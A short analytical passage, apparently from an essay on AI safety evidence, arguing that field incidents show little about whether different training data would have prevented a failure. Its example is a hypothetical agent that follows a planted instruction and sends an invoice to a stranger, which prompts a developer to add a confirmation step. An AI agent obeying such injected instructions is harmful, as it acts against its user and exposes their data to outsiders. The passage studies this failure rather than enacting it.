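Field evidence is weakest at showing whether better training data would have prevented a failure. Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction and sends an invoice to a stranger, and the developer then adds a confirmation step. The fix may work well, but it doesn't show whether the model had trained on planted instructions before, or whether more single-turn text would have helped.
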